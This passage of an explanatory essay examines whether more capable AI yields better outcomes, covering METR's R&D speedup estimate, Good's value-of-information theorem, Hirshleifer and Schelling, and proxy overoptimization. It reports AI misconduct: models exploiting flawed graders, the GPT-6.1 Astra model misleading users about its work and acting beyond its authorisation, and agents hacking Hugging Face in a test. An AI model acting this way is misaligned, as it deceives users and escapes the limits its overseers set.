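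METR published a different assessment on 5 November, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the speedup was 1.9 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

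The estimate has risen as newer models entered the data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz traces it from at least 1.5 times in one of Anthropic's autumn reports to 1.7 in another, and then to METR's 1.9, which includes models Anthropic hasn't released.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the evidence METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors. Naam mentions an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR says growth in computation doesn't explain the acceleration, but the 80% figure is still METR's judgement.

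Here too, the overall gain was smaller than the gains individuals reported. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, and the company as a whole was progressing only about twice as fast. Even a twofold increase would be remarkable for any tool. But METR measured progress in benchmark scores, mostly on tasks that are easy to check, so the figure is evidence that AI helps raise test scores faster. It doesn't show how much those scores are worth to anyone outside the company.

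### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

AI's most impressive results are in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list several from 2026, including an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow under an outside force, and hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI's systems produced in one batch.

Some of these results have been checked more thoroughly than others. Many of the manuscripts, and a proof of a conjecture about the speed of quantum computers, come with versions in Lean, a formal language for computer-checked proofs. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but this is far less work than checking a long proof. Manuscripts without a Lean version need human referees. Genewein and colleagues describe AI's refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain problems are for computers, only as "candidate"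 refutations.

AI has done so well at proving theorems partly because software can check the proofs. Suppose a system finds a valid proof in 1% of its attempts. In 300 independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and Lean can identify it automatically. A company that asked for 300 business plans would have to read them all, and might not know for years which one was right.

Capability in mathematics has turned almost entirely into output, and a verified proof is a real result. But most new theorems have no immediate use outside mathematics, and their practical value may take decades to appear.

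### Slow adoption, bottlenecks or the wrong tests

One explanation for the gap between scores and results is that people haven't yet reorganized their work around AI, as factory owners had to do with electricity. This fits McKinsey's figures, since large companies change slowly, but it fits AI companies less well. By October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at a time, yet the agents still failed at most tasks of four to eight hours. Slow adoption by individuals can't explain the GitHub results either, because the study compares developers who had already adopted the tools. Their teams may still need better ways to review code, so some of the gain could come later.

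Bottlenecks can explain why commits have increased much more than releases, but the same pattern would appear if AI wrote worse code and reviewers rejected more of it. A slightly better programming model would help at once if the code is bad. If reviewers are short of time, it would only lengthen the queue, until its code is reliable enough to need no review. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving reviewers unlabeled AI and human code, with equal time for each, and comparing how much they accept.

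When AI fails at a task before any human bottleneck comes into play, the problem seems to lie in the tests. The models that disappointed Epoch scored well on its own capability index and weren't held up by people, so they lacked something the index doesn't measure well. METR's results suggest that judgement is part of it, though judgement may also improve as companies learn to train for it.

Each of the three explanations is probably right in some cases. The bottleneck explanation is the most troublesome for the claim that greater intelligence always brings greater usefulness, because a system can really become more capable while its users gain almost nothing. A bad test means only that the system improved less than its score did, and slow adoption only delays the benefit.

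### What higher ability brings people

Psychologists have followed people for decades to find out whether more ability still helps among the most able. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley began in 1971, identified children of about 12 who did exceptionally well on a test meant for students about to enter university. Even within the top 1%, those in the highest quarter were later more likely than those in the lowest to earn doctorates, publish scientific papers and obtain patents.

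In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), Brown, Wai and Chabris looked for a level beyond which more cognitive ability stopped helping or did harm. They found none in four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Higher scores in youth went with better results in education, work and health, or made practically no difference.

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, in *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (2023), seem to contradict this. They compared the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the army's entrance test. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, or roughly IQ 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

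The two findings can both be true because Brown and colleagues study how well people of high ability do, while Keuschnigg and colleagues study how able the highest earners are. Higher ability can raise the average person's income even if the largest incomes depend mostly on luck, family or the choice of industry. For example, a brilliant engineer may earn more than a good engineer but less than a good banker.

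None of these studies can be extrapolated to machines far more capable than people, most obviously because their data cover only people. Among adults, reach increases almost perfectly linearly with height, but that doesn't tell us how useful it would be to be four metres tall in an ordinary house. And since IQ only compares people with one another, an IQ of 300 has no agreed meaning.

Income and university places are also imperfect measures of practical results, because they depend partly on doing better than others. If everyone became twice as able, there wouldn't be twice as many places at the top. So if wages level off as ability rises, that is weak evidence that the work itself stops improving.

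People also differ from one another much less than they differ from a machine that can copy itself. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, points out that talent multiplies over the levels of a complicated project. A programmer whose plan has twice as many steps, and who takes twice as long over each, needs four times as long. The difference grows with each level, so an advantage that looks modest among people could become enormous in a large project. But bottlenecks could limit this. The essay leaves open whether a superintelligent AI researcher would be three times or a thousand times as productive as a human one, and a study of Swedish wages can't narrow that range.

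## When more capability makes outcomes worse

Bottlenecks can leave a more capable system no more useful than before, but they don't explain how extra capability could do harm. One reason to think it can't is that an agent can always ignore new information or a new option. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that reasons correctly. Utility measures how much the agent values each result.

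### Why free information can't hurt

Suppose a farmer can plant rice, which earns $100 in a wet season and nothing in a dry one, or millet, which earns $60 either way. Wet and dry seasons are equally likely. Rice earns $50 on average, so the farmer plants millet.

Now the farmer gets a free forecast that is right 80% of the time. After a wet forecast, rice is worth $80 on average, so the farmer plants it. After a dry forecast, rice is worth only $20 on average, so the farmer plants millet for $60. Each forecast comes up half the time, so the farmer now earns $70 on average. If the forecast were right only 55% of the time, rice would be worth at most $55 on average, so the farmer would plant millet every year and earn $60, as before.

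For any two actions A and B, Good's result is

Σ P(k) × max(A_k, B_k) ≥ max( Σ P(k) × A_k , Σ P(k) × B_k ),

where k stands for each thing the agent might observe, P(k) is its probability, and A_k and B_k are the expected utilities of the two actions after that observation. The left side is the value of looking first. The right side is the value of choosing without looking, when the agent has to take the same action whatever the truth turns out to be. The larger of A_k and B_k is at least as large as either one, for every k, so the sum on the left can't be smaller than either sum on the right. The same proof works for any number of actions.

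*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes similar arguments that predate Good's, in an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Ramsey and Hosiasson were trying to explain why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide to action than one based on less.

Similar reasoning applies to new abilities. If the farmer learns to grow a third crop, the best of three crops can't be worth less than the best of two. But all this depends on several assumptions.

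- The information costs nothing. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, point out that this has to include time and missed opportunities as well as money.
- Getting the information doesn't change the situation. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the example of a film comedian who has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the example of a reader who finds out who the villain is before choosing a crime novel.
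- Nobody else reacts to what the agent knows. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee breaks down in games, where an agent's actions can alter the probabilities it faces.
- The agent will draw the right conclusions and then choose the best action.
- Its utility measures what really matters.

The theorem also holds only on average. The forecast is wrong one time in five, and a farmer who plants rice because it wrongly predicted a wet season would have done better without it.

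Ahmed and Salow argue that even a perfect reasoner can have grounds not to look at evidence. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows the direction to three neighbouring numbers. If the hand points at 53, the viewer learns only that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so a 60-cent bet that pays $1 on an even number looks like a bargain, and the viewer buys it and loses. At every position, a glance misleads the viewer about whether the number is odd or even, so anyone who understands the set-up should avoid looking. The example depends on the disputed idea that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. A viewer who knew that the evidence was "52 to 54" could work out that the hand was at 53.

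Even where Good's theorem holds, it applies only to the agent's own goal. A burglar benefits from learning which houses are empty, but the owners are worse off. Similarly, extra capability can help an AI system with the wrong goal achieve it while leaving its user worse off. It therefore matters whether extra capability harms the system's own goal, the user or other people.

### When other people react

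The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) that news can leave everyone worse off even when it destroys nothing. The same reasoning applies in an example simpler than his. Ana and Ben each have an even chance of harvesting 100 sacks of grain or nothing, and exactly one of them will succeed. Each values x sacks at √x, so each extra sack adds a little less value than the one before. If they agree in advance to share, each is certain of 50 sacks, worth √50, or about 7.07.

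Suppose someone announces who will succeed before the farmers have made the agreement. The lucky farmer then has no reason to share. Before the announcement, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of √100 = 10 or √0 = 0. The average is 5, the same value as 25 sacks for certain, so each would give up as many as 25 of their 50 sacks to prevent the announcement. Hirshleifer likewise concluded that a community of cautious people would pay someone who knew the future to keep quiet until they had traded.

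The result is different if only Ana can predict the harvest.

| Who can predict the harvest | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Ana, and Ben doesn't suspect it | 8.54 | 3.54 |
| Ana, and Ben knows she can | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

If Ben doesn't know that Ana can predict the harvests, she shares only when her own is going to fail, and gains at his expense. If he does know, he realizes that she will agree to share only when he is about to get all the grain, so he refuses. Ana reasons perfectly and still ends up worse off than if she couldn't predict anything. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the loss comes from Ben's reaction. Ana could avoid it by signing the agreement before she predicts the harvests.

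Accurate predictions of who will fall ill could undermine health insurance in the same way. Someone certain to need expensive treatment might find no affordable cover. But unlike Ana and Ben, patients can often act on bad news, for example by starting treatment early. Hirshleifer found that public information has social value when people can use it to change what they produce. *The Two Faces of Information* describes a similar conflict, in which public information lets people prepare for shocks but makes it harder to share the risk. The harm also depends on timing, since people who have already insured one another lose nothing when the news comes out.

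A prediction can enrich one person without benefiting people as a whole, as an example from Hirshleifer shows. A trader is due to receive 200 units of corn next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad. If he alone learns that conditions will be good, he can sell his claim to the 80 units, which he knows is worthless, and use the money to buy more corn for a good year. He ends up with 333 units instead of 200. The harvest is no larger, so the extra 133 units come from other people. An investment fund might pay a great deal for an AI system that makes such predictions, and its rivals would then have to buy one too, even though the funds would only learn slightly sooner what everyone was going to find out anyway.

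Having more options can make outcomes worse, just as having more knowledge can. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling looks back on his argument that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength". Suppose a company would pay up to $8,000 for a used van and the seller would accept anything above $6,000. If the company's buyer can approve any price, they might settle on $7,000. If the buyer can't spend more than $6,200 and has no way to reach the office, and the seller believes this, the seller's best choice is to accept $6,200. The limit on the buyer's authority saves the company $800. But if the seller has also sent an agent who can't accept less than $7,500, there is no sale and both sides lose.

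In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling writes that being fully rational and in control, or being thought so, doesn't always help. He mentions pedestrians who stop trucks by walking out in front of them. A driver may expect a pedestrian to jump back if he sees that she has noticed the truck, but will probably brake if she is staring at her phone.

An AI negotiator that could always find a way around its instructions might have trouble convincing anyone that it couldn't raise its offer. But a more capable negotiator might be better at making commitments that others believe, for example by letting them inspect its program. In Schelling's examples, lacking one particular option at the right moment helps, and knowing which option to give up takes some intelligence.

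### When the goal is only a stand-in

Developers usually can't write down exactly what they want from an AI system, so they train it to do well on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, such as the ratings people give its answers. Improving the proxy usually improves the real result at first. With enough optimization, though, the system finds ways to score better on the proxy without improving the real result.

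Suppose a system writes n answers to a question and submits the one that gets the highest score from an automatic grader. The quality of ordinary answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the grader measures it correctly. But one answer in a thousand is worthless and exploits a flaw that makes the grader give it full marks. The expected quality of the submitted answer is

0.999^n × n/(n + 1).

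The first part is the chance that none of the answers exploits the flaw. The second is the expected quality of the best of n ordinary answers.

| Answers the system writes | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw | Expected quality of the submitted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

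The grader's score keeps rising as the system writes more answers, but the actual quality for the user peaks at about 30 answers and then collapses.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one model as the judge in place of humans and trained other models to imitate its ratings. When they optimized a language model's answers to raise the imitators' ratings, the judge's ratings rose at first and later fell, while the imitators' ratings kept rising. Results were better with imitators that were larger or trained on more examples.

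The underlying problem is the flawed grader. Greater capability makes the flaw more harmful, but it can also help fix it, because a better model may make a better grader. In the invented example, if the flaw affected only one answer in a million, the system could write roughly 1,000 answers before quality began to fall. Whether users gain from a more capable system therefore depends partly on whether graders improve as fast as the systems they grade.

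### Longer reasoning and messier mistakes

More thinking can do harm even when the goal is correct. Researchers call it inverse scaling when accuracy falls as a model gets larger or uses more computation. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reviews studies in which larger language models showed more social bias or gave more false answers. Other studies found that extra capacity can lead models to imitate undesirable patterns or follow misleading signals.

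The paper then presents tasks on which models get less accurate as they reason for longer. This could happen, for example, when a question about the number of people in a room also mentions their ages and the price of the furniture. A model may get the answer right if it responds quickly, but longer reasoning gives it more chances to use the irrelevant numbers. Good's theorem doesn't rule out this loss of accuracy, because it assumes that the agent reasons correctly.

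The researchers designed these tasks to produce the effect, so we can't tell from them how common it is in ordinary use. Written-out reasoning helped greatly on Sinha and colleagues' running totals. It makes sense to give a model more time on problems where each step can be checked, and to test whether the extra time helps on other problems.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what kind of mistakes capable models make. They wanted to know whether models fail by consistently pursuing something nobody intended or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. To find out, they divided errors into bias, which is the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. For numerical answers, the average squared error is

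bias² + variance.

If the right answer is 100, a model that always says 90 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that says 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

In every task and leading model that one study measured, failures became more incoherent as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size differed between experiments, and the study concludes that larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

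A model's failures can become more incoherent even as its total error falls. If its squared bias falls from 90 to 9 and its variance from 10 to 6, its total error drops from 100 to 15, but its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 10% to 40%. Incoherence matters more for how users can protect themselves. They can reduce variance by running a model several times and averaging or comparing the answers, but repeated runs won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Neither averaging nor comparing answers helps if an agent has already deleted the wrong files.

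### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that was in several ways more capable than the one it was already selling. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, completed complex jobs by itself and was less "lazy". But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and occasionally carried on without checking with them or used outside tools and services when that could be risky. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

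Jain called this a trade-off. OpenAI wants a model that keeps working when a task gets hard but also stays within the limits set for it. The same persistence could make a model more useful for fixing bugs but also more dangerous, because it might keep trying to get around access restrictions. OpenAI hasn't shown that this happened with GPT-6.1, and the public knows about the tests only from the company's description.

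An agent that misreports its work can be less useful even if it succeeds more often. In the earlier example of a one-hour task with a ten-minute check, an agent that succeeded 80% of the time saved 38 minutes on average. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time saves only 29 minutes if the user can't trust its report and has to spend 25 minutes checking. Rare accidents can matter even more. If one task in a thousand causes $50,000 of damage, the expected loss is $50 per task, probably more than the value of the half hour the user saves.

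Greater capability can also harm other people. Digital Trends reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test earlier that summer. Agents less skilled at hacking could not have done this, whatever they were trying to achieve.

According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, OpenAI gave no new release date for GPT-6.1 but hoped to build later models on the same base. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI evidently thought it could fix or reduce the problem without giving up the extra capability, though releasing a successor doesn't prove that it succeeded.

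### Intelligence and the survival of a species

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, the philosopher David Klotz (2026) asks the much broader question of whether general intelligence helps a species survive over millions of years, and concludes that nobody knows. He thinks it may do more harm than good, and that an AGI could inherit the problem even if its goals matched ours. He doesn't claim to have proved that intelligence is harmful or that humanity is doomed.

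His first piece of evidence is how long other forms of life have lasted. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years, 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for around three billion. But *Homo sapiens* is one species, while "horseshoe crabs" covers a group of species, most of which are extinct. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, so ours, at about 300,000, isn't unusually short-lived. If we count lineages instead, every living thing, including us, has ancestors going back billions of years.

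Klotz acknowledges another problem, survivorship bias. Suppose a million lineages without general intelligence each have a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 400 million years. We would expect about one to last that long, and we would notice it. If intelligence made survival a thousand times more likely, a single intelligent lineage would still have only a one-in-a-thousand chance. We can therefore infer almost nothing about whether intelligence helps from the existence of some ancient lineages without it.

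Klotz also considers mass extinctions. The survivors of the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and live in burrows or water. Researchers don't list intelligence among the traits that helped, but no animal alive then could have understood what was happening or stored years of food in advance. Klotz accepts that a more intelligent species might do better but calls this speculative. It has been a little less speculative since 2022, when NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. Deflecting an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs would be far harder.

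Evidence on the effects of brain size is mixed. Klotz cites one study that found lower death rates among bird species with relatively large brains and another that found a greater risk of extinction among large-brained mammals. Large brains lengthen pregnancy and limit the number of young, so a species recovers slowly when many of its members die. A trait that helps individuals can therefore endanger the species. This example has little relevance to software, which people can copy in minutes.

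Klotz's most serious argument is that general intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy that threatens the whole species that uses it. The same abilities that gave us physics and medicine also gave us nuclear weapons and may give us engineered pandemics. He believes people create such dangers faster than they learn to control them.

Other organisms can also ruin their surroundings. The US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in Alaska in 1944. They multiplied to about 6,000, ate most of the lichen they depended on in winter, and then nearly all died. The collapse didn't affect reindeer elsewhere, but people can now endanger their entire species at once.

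Long-term survival depends mostly on whether the danger falls over time. If human-made threats carried a constant 1% risk of extinction per century, our chance of surviving them for 10,000 years would be about 37%, and for a million years almost zero. If the risk began at 10% per century but halved every century, our chance of surviving these threats forever would be about 81%. A higher risk today can therefore still allow a much better future if people keep reducing it. We have lived with nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, too short a time to tell which pattern we are following.

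Klotz overstates the risk when he writes that every major capability brings a corresponding existential risk. Smallpox vaccination saved enormous numbers of people without creating a danger on that scale. He is more convincing when he argues that well-intentioned AI could still add to the risk, since its actions might have consequences it can't predict. An AI that faithfully helped its users could make dangerous biology easier for the few who wanted to do harm. It could also help develop vaccines and detect outbreaks, but an attacker needs to succeed only once.

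Individuals and countries may gain from greater intelligence even as humanity becomes less safe. A government that develops a more destructive weapon may deter its enemies better, but each enemy has the same reason to build one. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to one agent at a time, and each government could be making the best choice available to it.
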